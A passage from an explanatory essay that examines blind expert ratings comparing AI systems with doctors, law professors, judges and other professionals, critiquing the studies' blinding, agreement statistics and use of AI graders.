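The dermatologists' preference may also be smaller than reported. In the paper's table of scores, the ten human authors average about 7.48 and the two models about 7.18, a gap of 0.3 points rather than the reported 0.46. Individual dermatologists' averages ranged from 6.87 to 8.17, so scores varied more among dermatologists than between the human and model averages. GPT-4o came sixth, ahead of five of the ten humans. o3 did badly, and a separate analysis that allowed for differences between cases and evaluators also found its scores significantly lower than the humans'.

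Sengupta and Panda suggest that o3 drew on the latest international research and proposed treatments that are unfamiliar or hard to get in India. The dermatologists would then have marked those plans down, while Gemini, trained on similar literature, would have scored them higher. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Even if it's true, the dermatologists may have been right to mark the plans down, because patients don't benefit from drugs they can't get, and feasibility was one of the scoring criteria. The instructions may also have contributed, since the study describes the task as writing a practical, actionable strategy, but the models were prompted for the "optimum" one.

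Other explanations are possible. Each dermatologist had just written a plan for the same case and may have favoured plans that resembled it, as the MYCIN evaluators may also have done. An unusual choice of drug could have revealed that a plan came from a machine, even after GPT-4 had evened out the prose. The study did not ask evaluators to guess the source, so there's no way to check. Gemini may also share tendencies unrelated to good treatment with OpenAI's models, since developers train all of them on much of the same text.

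Gemini and the dermatologists didn't agree about the human plans either. The ranking of the ten dermatologists by their colleagues' scores had almost no relationship to the ranking by Gemini's scores (a rank correlation of about −0.04, where 1 would be the same order). The dermatologist their colleagues scored highest came second to last among the humans in Gemini's ranking. If the disagreement were only about machine-written plans, the two rankings should have been more alike. Part of the mismatch must be noise, because Gemini scored each plan only once, but it is a reason to doubt that Gemini's scores measure the same quality as the dermatologists' scores, just without the human prejudice.

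The disagreement shows that a blind rating depends on who gives it, and that a model can't simply replace a panel of experts. To find out whose plans were better, the researchers would have needed an independent standard, such as how patients fared on each plan.

### An unblinded comparison in urgent care

The most widely quoted result for AI in everyday practice comes from a study without source-blinding. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (2025), by Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, examined 461 visits to an online urgent-care clinic run by Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group, with the technology company K Health. Patients answered about 25 questions in a chat. K Health's system used these answers and the medical record to suggest diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A doctor then saw the patient by video and made the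 decision.

Four experienced physicians served as evaluators, with two or three on each case. They rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits (95% confidence interval 72.7 to 80.9) and the treating doctors' decisions optimal in 67.1% (62.9 to 71.1). They rated 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the doctors' decisions potentially harmful.

The evaluators scored the AI and the doctor equally in 67.9% of visits, the AI higher in 20.8%, and the doctor higher in 11.3%. The AI's win rate is therefore 21% if ties don't count as wins, 55% if each tie counts as half a win, and 65% if ties are dropped.

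The evaluators knew which recommendations came from the AI, so they might have judged those more harshly, as some of MYCIN's early evaluators seem to have done. But K Health paid for the study and its employees carried out the adjudication, so the evaluators might instead have favoured its product. Their close agreement, with an average kappa of 0.76, does not rule out a shared bias.

Blinding this study would have been difficult because the evaluators learned about the patient from a transcript of the video visit, and a transcript normally includes the doctor explaining the decision. The researchers could have cut the transcript off before the explanation and put both sets of recommendations into the same format, but the evaluators would then have lost whatever the patient said later in the visit.

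The comparison would have been uneven even with perfect blinding, because the doctors could scroll down to see the AI's suggestions before deciding. Nobody knows how often they did. If they often followed good suggestions, the study understates the difference between the AI and a doctor working alone.

The choice of visits also favoured the AI. The researchers included only types of symptoms on which the system had already proved accurate. Its designers had programmed it to withhold most advice when it was unsure whether a patient needed an emergency department. This removed 133 of 639 otherwise suitable visits, about a fifth, whereas the doctors had to decide in every case.

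The AI gave its advice before the video visit and couldn't change it. Zeltzer and colleagues report that the doctors were better at adapting to new information, while the AI was better at catching warning signs and following guidelines. Because the evaluators' definition of optimal care included following guidelines, one of the AI's strengths counted directly toward its ratings.

The study is reasonable evidence that K Health's system gives good advice on common complaints when its confidence is high, but weaker evidence that the system is ten points better than a doctor.

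### AMIE's plans for clinic patients

Google's experimental system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) questions patients in a text chat instead of relying on notes written by someone else. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with real patients at a primary care clinic belonging to the same Boston hospital as the emergency study. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the study's publication in *The Lancet* in October 2026.

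A hundred patients chatted with AMIE in the five days before an urgent appointment, while a physician watched in case the conversation became unsafe. Two patients missed their appointments, so the study compared AMIE with the clinicians who saw the other 98. The clinicians were mostly attending physicians, but also included residents and nurse practitioners. The researchers extracted their diagnoses and plans from the patients' charts. AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, but neither patients nor clinicians saw it.

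The evaluators were eight internists working in panels of three, and the study used the median of each panel's ratings. AMIE tended to list more diagnoses than the clinicians, so the researchers cut the longer list in each case to match the shorter one. A Gemini model then put both management plans into the same template of tests, treatment and follow-up.

The evaluators found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses (p = 0.6) or in the appropriateness (p = 0.1) or safety (p = 1.0) of the plans. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004).

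A finding of no significant difference does not show that AMIE was as good, because 98 patients may be too few to reveal a modest gap. To show non-inferiority, the researchers would have had to decide in advance how much worse AMIE could acceptably be, and then show that any gap was smaller than that.

The blinding was also weaker than Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues suggest. They call it robust because evaluators guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right "only 59%" of the time. But the paper's wording and confidence interval indicate that the 59% is a share of all 98 cases, including those without a guess. Evaluators therefore made about 58 right guesses and 24 wrong ones, so 71% of their guesses were right, when chance would give about half. Bang's blinding index is (58 − 24) ÷ 98, or about 0.35, well outside the range that indicates good blinding.

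The evaluators may have been able to recognise AMIE's plans. The same panels rated AMIE's conversations with the patients, in which AMIE had presented its possible diagnoses. Some evaluators had also supervised AMIE's chats with other patients and would have been familiar with its habits. The plans themselves could also have contained clues. AMIE did not examine the patients, so it had to allow for more possibilities, which can lead to more tests. A long list of tests makes a plan less practical and more expensive, and it also suggests that AMIE wrote the plan. The clinicians' higher scores on practicality and cost may therefore reflect a real fault in AMIE's plans, a bias against a recognisable machine, or both.

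The comparison favoured the clinicians in other ways. They could examine the patient and read the medical record, and AMIE could do neither. They could also read AMIE's conversation with the patient, including its list of diagnoses, so the evaluators were comparing AMIE with clinicians who had AMIE's help. In 57% of the 44 surveys in which clinicians didn't report missing the conversation, they said it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

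The researchers also checked AMIE against an independent standard. Three internists who hadn't seen its output read each patient's chart eight weeks later and agreed on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list included that diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases, and its first choice was right in 55. But in 52 cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the internists often had to rely on the treating clinician's judgment. Scoring the clinicians against that standard would have been circular, and the study gives no comparable accuracy figure for them.

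### AMIE's plans over several visits

Google also tested AMIE on treatment that takes more than one appointment. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* by Saab, Stutz and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026), AMIE and 21 primary care doctors held text chats with actors playing patients in 100 scenarios, each with three visits. According to Google Research, the later visits tested whether AMIE could remember what it had learned and adapt its plan to new symptoms and results.

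Specialist physicians then rated the plans without knowing the source. They found AMIE's overall management reasoning non-inferior to the doctors' and its treatments and tests more precise and closer to clinical guidelines. Non-inferiority is a stronger claim than the clinic study's lack of a significant difference, but the patients were fictional.

The result also depends on how good the doctors were. In the referees' reports, which the journal published under the title *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2026), one referee, a physician, was troubled by a sample conversation about a case of rheumatoid arthritis. The comparison doctor had jumped to a conclusion without asking further questions. Other physicians who saw the exchange shared the referee's concern. The referee thought the doctor in the other sample behaved much more like a real physician. Two conversations can't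 show whether the comparison doctors were generally poor. Google later agreed to release all 120 scenarios it had written, including 20 used for validation.

Another referee pointed out that the researchers measured agreement with British guidelines, although the doctors worked in India and Canada. A good doctor in Toronto could lose marks by following Canadian guidance. This objection applies mainly to AMIE's lead in following guidelines and less to its overall rating.

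Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at the University of Edinburgh who didn't take part in the study, thought most of AMIE's advantage lay in precision and completeness, not in clear differences in clinical correctness. Zhao (赵) reports her view in *《自然》刊登研究*, a Chinese news article on the paper. A text-generating system can add doses and follow-up dates almost instantly, while a doctor has to type them. These details are useful to a patient, but a plan that includes them can still be wrong.

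General-purpose models had overtaken the tested version of AMIE, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, before the paper came out. The peer review file describes a rerun with simulated patients and automated scoring, in which the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash did substantially better without any of AMIE's additions. Blind rating by specialists is slow, so developers have often replaced the system by the time the results are published. o1 had also been replaced by the time the emergency study came out.

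### What the ratings leave out

None of the systems in these studies examined a patient. In the emergency study, o1 read examination findings that doctors and nurses had collected, so its later lists depended on their skill as well as its own. Sengupta and Panda gave dermatologists only written descriptions, although dermatologists normally look at the skin.

It is hard to measure how much doctors lose by working only from text, but *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) describes a pilot in which AMIE and primary care doctors saw patient actors by text, by audio, or by video with sound. On treatment plans, AMIE scored 61.3% by text and 62.5% by video, while the doctors scored 53.8% by text and 67.5% by video. The doctors trailed AMIE by text but led by video, which shows how much a ranking could depend on the format. However, the confidence intervals overlap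 heavily, so the reversal may be due to chance, and an automated system did the scoring, not blinded experts.

Even by video, AMIE outscored the doctors on perception and examination, though a video call doesn't let anyone press on a painful abdomen or listen to a chest. The doctors' score rose from 26.2% by text to 55.0% by video, while AMIE's rose from 42.5% to 70.4%.

A single rating also leaves out what the doctor would do next. Much of primary care is trying something sensible and changing course if it doesn't work, so a modest first plan with a prompt review may serve a patient better than an elaborate one. The multi-visit AMIE study allowed for this, but the patients' responses to treatment were written in advance. In the Boston clinic, the researchers followed real patients for eight weeks, but those patients had received their clinicians' plans rather than AMIE's, so nobody knows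 whether AMIE's plans would have helped them more or harmed them.

Finding out requires a trial that assigns some patients to care with the AI and others to care without it. Google is preparing a nationwide randomised study with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, according to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*.

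## Blind ratings of legal answers and opinions

Researchers who want to know whether an AI reasons well about law depend heavily on expert ratings, and they have few ways to find out when the experts are wrong. Law rarely has an equivalent of the medical trial, which can eventually show whether patients did better on an AI's advice. Even when a higher court reverses a judgment, the reversal is another legal opinion, and lawyers can still disagree about who was right.

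### Volokh's test for an AI judge

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, proposed source-blind judging as a way to decide whether a program could replace a lawyer or even a judge. He called it the Modified John Henry Test, after the railroad worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill and won. A program and about ten human practitioners do the same ten or so tasks, such as writing legal briefs. A panel of about ten experts rates the results without knowing who did which. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average practitioner.

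Volokh chose the average performer as the standard because John Henry was unusually strong, and the railroad could never have hired a whole team like him. The program only has to match the people it would replace, but in some jobs those people are very good. A program considered for a seat on the Supreme Court would be compared with experienced appellate judges.

Volokh wants the panel to rate legal opinions by how persuasive they are. Clients hire lawyers to persuade courts, so retired judges could test a brief-writing program by saying which briefs persuaded them most. Judges also employ staff attorneys to draft opinions, which should persuade the losing party that the court considered its arguments and persuade an appeal court that there is no reason to reverse. A program that can argue either side could draft an opinion for every possible outcome and submit the one it estimates is most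 persuasive, which would mean choosing the outcome as well as writing the opinion. If its opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as human judges' opinions did, Volokh would let it decide cases itself, given protection against hacking and the necessary constitutional changes.

Volokh prefers to judge opinions by persuasion rather than correctness because experts disagree about what is correct, and a single expert may find several answers defensible. Each evaluator can still say whether an opinion convinced them that its result was legally right. Lawyers often admire an argument without accepting its conclusion, and that admiration wouldn't count. A rating form would therefore need careful wording. Evaluators asked "Which opinion is more persuasive?" might reward craft, while "Do you now agree with this result?" is closer to what Volokh has in mind.

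### Does persuading the panel show that an opinion is correct?

Volokh thinks it makes little sense to tell a program that its judgments keep convincing you but that it is bad at judging. He is right about any single opinion, because nobody can be convinced by an opinion and also believe it is wrong. But an evaluator who has been wrongly persuaded before can accept each of a hundred opinions and still expect a few of them to be mistaken. The panel's approval rate measures only how often the evaluators were convinced, so finding out how often they were convinced of something false would require an independent standard.

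The program chooses an outcome based on what will persuade, which makes the problem worse because some of what persuades people has nothing to do with the law. Suppose it can write an opinion for the plaintiff that would convince most of the panel, and an equally convincing one for the defendant. The panel's approval would then depend much more on the program's writing than on who should win. Researchers could check for this by splitting the panel at random and showing one half the opinion for the plaintiff and the other half the opinion for the defendant. If both halves were convinced, persuasion would be a poor guide to the right result.

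Volokh expects retired judges to resist manipulation because they have spent decades listening to lawyers try to persuade them. They should be harder to mislead than lay readers of legal advice. In court, however, each side's lawyers point out precedents that the other side left out. An evaluator who reads only the finished opinion doesn't have that help, so a fair test would also give the panel both sides' briefs and the evidence.

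He concedes that evaluators have biases and fall for fallacies, but replies that the people who choose human judges do too. Without an objective measure, he argues, the best anyone can do is pick trusted evaluators and see who persuades them. This is a good practical defence, because nobody asks more of human judges before appointing them. It supports treating humans and machines alike, though an opinion that persuades evaluators may still be wrong.

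For questions of fact, Volokh replaces persuasion with accuracy as the test. He would show the program and several experienced judges recordings of testimony in which some witnesses lie and others are mistaken. The organisers would know the truth, perhaps because decisive evidence emerged later or because they had withheld some, and would use it as an independent standard for scoring the program and the judges.

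He also suggests something similar for AI arbitrators, which would settle private disputes out of court. A consumer group and a business group could agree on a set of test cases and a range of acceptable results for each. This method still relies on human opinion, but the groups would commit to those ranges before reading anything the program wrote, so its eloquence could not sway them. Judges with different legal philosophies could do the same for court cases, at least where they managed to agree.

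There is some evidence that the quality of legal reasoning can be unrelated to whether the result is correct. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, had three people rate the reasoning that language models gave for their predictions. It found essentially no relationship between the quality of a model's reasoning and whether its prediction matched the court's decision. The court can be wrong as well, so a mismatch isn't always an error by the model. But if well-reasoned answers were usually right, and the court was usually right, some relationship should have appeared.

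### Sixteen contracts professors

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger blind comparison of AI and law professors on a simpler kind of legal work, answering first-year students' questions about contract law. Sixteen professors from fourteen US law schools took part, all of whom taught from the same casebook.

The professors submitted questions, and the researchers selected 40: ten on particular cases or statutes, ten on legal doctrine, ten hypotheticals and ten on policy. In one hypothetical, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then shouts "I REVOKE!" through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway there. The question is whether the winner can still claim the prize.

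Each professor answered ten questions that other people had written. The professors were asked to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to do no research if possible. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, also answered the questions. NotebookLM could consult the casebook.

The professors then read pairs of unsigned answers and chose the one they would rather give a student. They could not declare a tie, and they never rated their own answers. They could also flag any answer as bad enough to harm a student's learning. They made 2,918 choices in total. Every pair contained at least one AI answer, and some contained two.

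| | Win rate | Harm flags |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.92% | 3.41% |
| NotebookLM | 74.75% | 3.64% |
| Professors, average | 24.67% | 12.06% |
| Professors, lowest to highest | 2.96% to 51.15% | 1.00% to 39.75% |

The two AI systems won an average of 75.33% of their comparisons with professors. Each of the sixteen evaluators chose the AI's answer over a colleague's at least 56% of the time. Only the best professor won about half of their comparisons with the AI systems.

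Evaluators flagged AI answers as harmful 3.53% of the time and professors' answers 12.06% of the time. These rates measure how often an evaluator who read an answer flagged it. Another evaluator might have disagreed, so the second figure is not the share of professors' answers that were harmful. One professor had a rate of nearly 40%, but the average for the other fifteen would still be about 10%. The professor with the lowest rate, 1%, did better than either AI.

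Gemini's win rate varied little by type of question, from 74% on hypotheticals to 77% on cases and statutes. Salinas and colleagues say many legal questions have no single right answer, so they asked for preferences instead of marking answers right or wrong. Yet the professors who wrote the questions labelled 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer. For those 24, the researchers could have checked each response against the law and reported how often each side was correct. That would have shown whether the professors ever preferred a wrong answer because it was better written.

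### What a 75% win rate means

Salinas and colleagues also ranked the competitors with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise choices into a single scale. The model gives each competitor a strength, *s*, and predicts the result of a comparison from the two strengths:

P(i beats j) = s_i ÷ (s_i + s_j)

A competitor with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%, of comparisons. Conversely, if the AI wins 75.33% of the time and the professors win 24.67%, the ratio of their strengths is 0.7533 ÷ 0.2467, or about 3.

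The model can rank professors whose answers were never compared with each other, because evaluators compared every professor's answers with the AI systems' answers. The best professor won 51.15% of those comparisons, which gives a strength slightly above the AI's. The weakest won 2.96%, which gives a strength about one thirty-third of the AI's. By this rough calculation, the best professor would beat the weakest about 97% of the time. That gap is far larger than the one between the AI and the average professor, so a student's gain from switching to the AI would depend heavily on the professor.

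In the model's ranking, Gemini came first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third. NotebookLM ranked below Gemini even though it is largely built on the same model and had access to the casebook. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Gemini was already strong in first-year contract law, and that long extracts from the book may have been a distraction.

Evaluators had to choose, and a slight preference counted as much as a strong one, so a strength ratio of 3 does not mean that the AI's answers were three times as good. If the AI's answers had always been slightly clearer, the AI would have won every comparison, and its estimated strength would have been infinite.

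The model also uses a single number to describe each competitor, which is only approximately accurate here. The two systems' records against the professors imply that Gemini would beat NotebookLM about 52% of the time, but it won about 60% of their direct comparisons. Chance may explain part of the difference, and evaluators may also look for different things when both answers are polished.

### How much of the lead was style?

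The researchers tried to prevent the AI from winning by writing more. The professors had submitted model answers with their questions, and the middle half of these ran from 50 to 108 words. The researchers told both AI systems to stay within that range, aim for about 90 words, and go up to 155 only if the question needed it. They did not match the length of the AI's answer to that of the professors' answers on the same question. The professors had a time limit but no word target when they later wrote the answers that evaluators rated.

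Length still made a difference. Of the seven features that Salinas and colleagues measured in each answer by counting words, punctuation and the like, it was the strongest predictor of the evaluators' choices. With the other features held constant, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival (on a logarithmic scale) had about 1.9 times the odds of winning. Answers did worse if they were easier to read, or if they asked the student questions or offered similar teaching prompts. Citing more legal authorities, sounding confident and having a clearer structure made no significant difference.

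The researchers then used these features to predict how often the AI would have won if nothing else mattered. They sorted the comparisons into ten groups by how much style favoured the AI, and compared the predictions with the results. The AI generally won more often than predicted, and the difference was largest in the group where style favoured it least. Salinas and colleagues conclude that content probably explains part of the AI's lead.

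Style probably explains part of the lead, but the analysis can't show how much. Counting words and punctuation misses much of what makes prose pleasant to read, such as a smooth explanation or the absence of hasty slips. The effect of anything the seven features missed falls into the unexplained part of the lead, together with the effect of content. Length can also reflect content, since a longer answer may include an exception that a shorter one left out. A more direct test would have a model rewrite every answer in the same style, as Sengupta and Panda did with dermatologists' treatment plans, and then check that the legal content hadn't changed.

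Salinas and colleagues report no test of whether the evaluators could guess the source. They standardised the typography and formatting but left in phrases such as "This is a great question!", because many of the professors had used them too. They also warned the evaluators that such phrases were not a reliable sign of AI. Still, evaluators saw several pairs on the same question in a row and each made as many as 200 choices, so they had many chances to learn an AI's habits.

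Leakage seems unlikely to have created the AI's lead, however. The professors knew that the study was comparing their profession with a machine. If they recognised the machine's answers, they would presumably have favoured their colleagues out of professional pride. A professor impressed by AI could have favoured the machine instead, but all sixteen preferred the AI, so this bias would explain the result only if they all shared it.

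### Whether the professors shared a standard

The professors' votes would be weak evidence of what makes a good legal answer if they reflected only personal taste, so Salinas and colleagues measured how often two evaluators agreed when they saw the same pair of answers, one from Gemini and one from a professor. They agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on cases and statutes, and 65% on doctrine and hypotheticals.

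The researchers compared these figures with a minimum, which they describe as the agreement expected if evaluators shared a liking for the AI but otherwise followed their own tastes. If a fraction *p* of the evaluators chose Gemini, the minimum is |1 − 2p|. Observed agreement tended to be well above this minimum, which they take as evidence of a common professional standard.

But agreement can never fall below that minimum. If four evaluators split two against two, two of the six possible pairs agree, so agreement is 33%. The minimum in that case is |1 − 2 × 0.5| = 0, which even evaluators who tossed coins would exceed.

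A better benchmark is how often evaluators would agree if each picked Gemini about 76% of the time regardless of the particular answers. This chance agreement is about 64%, calculated the same way as for MYCIN's evaluators. The professors' 65% agreement on hypotheticals and doctrine is barely higher than that, while their 77% on policy is clearly higher. Kappa is roughly 0.4 for policy and below 0.1 for hypotheticals, so the professors agreed more than MYCIN's evaluators on policy and less on hypotheticals.

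The professors agreed that the AI's answers were usually better, but on hypotheticals they hardly agreed on when a colleague's answer was better than the AI's. This casts some doubt on the idea of a shared standard, since hypotheticals test how well someone applies rules to new facts, which is the main skill that law schools teach.

Other results in the paper support the idea better. Evaluators were more likely to choose a professor's answer over the AI's when the other evaluators rated that professor highly. Salinas and colleagues also checked whether the AI's answers satisfied only weaker experts. They found no sign of this, as professors whose own answers did well chose the AI about as often as the rest.

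### Professors rating their peers

The sixteen evaluators were also the people the AI was compared with. The raters therefore knew the subject, but the results describe how one small group sees itself. The researchers invited all sixty professors who had recently taught from the casebook, and those who accepted came disproportionately from top-ranked law schools. The participants also appear to be among the paper's authors, who include sixteen professors from fourteen law schools besides Stanford. Three of those sixteen wrote the casebook.

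Evaluators had written their own answers to a quarter of the questions and might have favoured answers that resembled them. If professors think alike, this should have helped their colleagues, which makes the AI's lead more impressive. The three-minute limit on professors' answers makes it less impressive. That limit is realistic when students are waiting, but an AI can produce a well-organised paragraph in seconds, whereas a professor with half an hour might have caught an error or added a useful example. The study shows that the AI beat experts' quick answers, which are what most students get.

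The evaluators tested only two AI systems, in August 2025, so the researchers used Meta's Llama-4 Maverick to rate newer ones. They chose it after finding that it agreed with the majority of the professors as often as the most typical professor did. Maverick ranked every AI system above the professors, with Claude Opus 4.7 at the top. The check on Maverick was fairly easy to pass, though. When comparing an AI answer with a professor's, the majority usually preferred the AI's, so a rater that always picked the AI would have agreed with the majority on most of those pairs.

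Results elsewhere in law suggest caution about AI graders. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports on AI systems that sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o marked the scripts using the official criteria and a correct legal analysis. Its marks were close to the human examiners' for style but much higher for legal substance. In the study of human rights cases, three models used as evaluators were consistent with one another, but *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* warns that they followed a pattern common to models and were no substitute for human raters. Newer systems probably do answer contract questions better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Maverick's ranking is weak evidence of that.

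### Court decisions

Answering students' questions differs from deciding cases. A student's question comes with the facts settled, and the answer takes about 90 words and binds nobody. A judge has to decide which witnesses to believe, address arguments from both sides, and issue a ruling that may take away someone's home or freedom. The contracts study supports using AI to answer routine legal questions, though Salinas and colleagues point out that they measured professors' preferences rather than how much students learned.

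We have found no clear example of a study in which experts blindly rated an AI's court judgments or arbitral awards against a human's. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran have compared how a language model and human judges ruled, but they did not have experts blindly rate the opinions.

An experiment in Pakistan comes closer to real courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built an assistant called JudgeGPT, which runs on OpenAI models and can search Pakistani statutes and past rulings. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. Most received the assistant and training in how to use it. A second group received the assistant but only a general course on technology and law, and a third took only the general course.

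Districts with more judges in the trained group resolved more cases. In a district with the median share of such judges, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. Appeals per resolved case did not rise. That is mildly reassuring about quality, but people decide whether to appeal for many reasons, including the cost. Reversals by higher courts would be more informative, but it may take years for enough appeals to finish.

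The experiment included blind ratings of pairs of judicial opinions. Both opinions in a pair were by the same judge, one from before the training and one from after, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini chose the better one. Human judges had decided every case, so the ratings did not compare a human with a machine. To check GPT-5-mini's choices, two experienced Pakistani lawyers each rated 90 pairs without knowing who the judge was or which opinion came first. Excluding ties, the lawyers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with GPT-5-mini 71% of the time.

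GPT-5-mini preferred the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the assistant and targeted training, compared with 42% for judges without the assistant. This is weak evidence of better writing because the analysis covers only 259 judges. A more cautious statistical test gives a p-value of 0.19, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The grader may also have favoured opinions written with the assistant. After the training, judges with the assistant submitted opinions containing more text that a detector classed as AI-generated. Models tend to rate writing from their own model family more highly, and both JudgeGPT and the grader came from OpenAI. This particular bias does not apply to the two lawyers, but Mehmood and colleagues used their ratings only to measure agreement with the grader, not to estimate the assistant's effect.

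Researchers could use Pakistan's closed case files to run a test closer to Volokh's. They could give the same files to a language model and to several trial judges who had not seen them, and ask each for a full opinion. Retired judges would then read the files and write down their own rulings before rating the unsigned opinions. The researchers could compare the rulings with the ratings to see how often a well-written opinion had changed an evaluator's mind, and whether the model's opinions did so more often than the trial judges'.

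## Blind comparisons of professional work in 44 occupations

The broadest use of source-blind judging is in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), a set of 1,320 tasks that OpenAI built to compare AI systems with professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors, mechanical engineers and concierges. *GDPval* covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, the mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total earnings. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own jobs. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and had experts compare AI and human work on those.

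### From brief to verdict

One task is for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club lets incoming members stay on the property while they buy or build a house, and it wants a manual that shows its concierges how to enter these reservations. The manual should be a branded PDF that works in print and on screen. The task comes with two Word files, one listing the steps and one containing screenshots.

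An experienced concierge supplies one PDF manual and the AI produces another. Another expert concierge reads the brief and the reference files, then picks the better of the two unlabelled PDFs or calls a tie, and gives written reasons. Patwardhan and colleagues' conference poster on *GDPval* (2026) shows this task with a human's PDF and one by GPT-5, but doesn't give the verdict. If the evaluator preferred the human's manual, for example because the AI's left out the screenshots, the AI would score 0. It would score 0.5 for a tie and 1 for a win.

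Each model attempted every task three times, and three evaluators graded each attempt, which gives nine verdicts per task and 1,980 per model. But each occupation has only five tasks, so a model's score in a single occupation is much less reliable than its overall score.

The human competitors were probably better than average, since OpenAI accepted fewer than a tenth of the people who applied to write tasks. Any who had written the brief themselves also had an advantage, because they knew what they wanted from it. To limit this advantage, a reviewer from the same occupation checked that a colleague could complete the task with the information provided.

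### Results in 2025 and 2026

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the first results of OpenAI's test, from September 2025. Evaluators rated its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. Claude is made by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

GPT-5 won or tied in 38.8% of tasks, according to the news site CoinGeek. A table in the paper gives GPT-5 a "win rate" of 39.0% and defines this as wins alone. Wins alone can't exceed wins and ties combined, so the table's figure probably includes ties.

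When ties count as successes, a score of 50% is slightly below parity. Two equally good competitors who tied 10% of the time would each win 45% of the time and score 55%. The parity line on the 2026 poster is nevertheless at 50%.

The scores rose quickly. All the figures in this table count wins and ties together:

| Published | Model | Wins or ties | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 38.8% | Experts |
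| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | Experts |
| 2026 (poster) | Best model | about 74% | Experts |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | Not specified |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | Not specified |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | Not specified |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | Not specified |

The April figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Its results table labels them only "wins or ties", so either experts or OpenAI's automated grader could have produced them. The poster's 74% is therefore the latest result that clearly comes from human experts. OpenAI's table of professional benchmarks for *GPT-6 Astra*, which it launched in September 2026, doesn't include GDPval.

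Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, points out that OpenAI's public leaderboard reports wins separately from wins plus ties. The April table doesn't, but GPT-5.5 lost only 15.1% of its comparisons, so it won more often than it lost unless about 70% were ties. Claude Opus 4.1 lost 52.4%, which is more than it could have won even with no ties.

### How often the experts agreed

Two experts who graded the same piece of AI work agreed 71% of the time. OpenAI's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed with an expert 66% of the time. Both figures count it as half an agreement when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner.

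Patwardhan and colleagues conclude that the automated grader comes within five points of the experts' level of agreement. But chance accounts for much of this agreement, especially when a model is weak. Chance agreement is 78% for GPT-4o, whose win rate was 12.5%, and about 50% for Claude Opus 4.1. The average over the five models for which the paper gives a figure is about 59%.

By this rough calculation, kappa is about 0.3 for two experts and 0.17 for an expert and the automated grader. The experts agreed with each other somewhat more than MYCIN's evaluators did. The automated grader's agreement with an expert was above chance by a little over half as much as a second expert's would be. The paper does not use kappa because the scores have three ordered levels, although a weighted version of kappa exists for such scores.

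The experts' disagreements also affected individual verdicts. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate how bad GPT-5's work was in comparisons it had lost. In 23% of these ratings, the expert thought GPT-5 should have won.

### Why plain text scored so badly

Win rates varied widely by file type. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 45% on Excel files, 46% on PDFs, 48% on PowerPoint presentations and 50% on other formats, but only 14% on plain text. GPT-5 scored 36% on Excel files, 49% on other formats and 22% on plain text. These figures probably include ties, since most of Claude's are close to its overall win-or-tie rate of 47.6%.

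The Decoder suggests that good layout impressed the evaluators even when the content was no better. The AI would lose this advantage in plain text. This explanation fits the finding by Patwardhan and colleagues that Claude excelled in formatting and slide design.

GPT-5's results fit this explanation less well. More than half of the PDFs it generated contained black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors, yet it did worse on plain text, where it couldn't make such mistakes. Layout did matter to the evaluators, though. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files carefully, gave it some internet access and had a second copy of GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts, its win rate rose by five points and it made far fewer formatting errors.

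Differences between the tasks may explain much of the gap. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work. If those tasks depended more on tact or judgment, for example, a model could do badly on them whatever the file type. The gap may also reflect a real difference in substance, because being able to run code helps a model build a spreadsheet but not write a delicate email.

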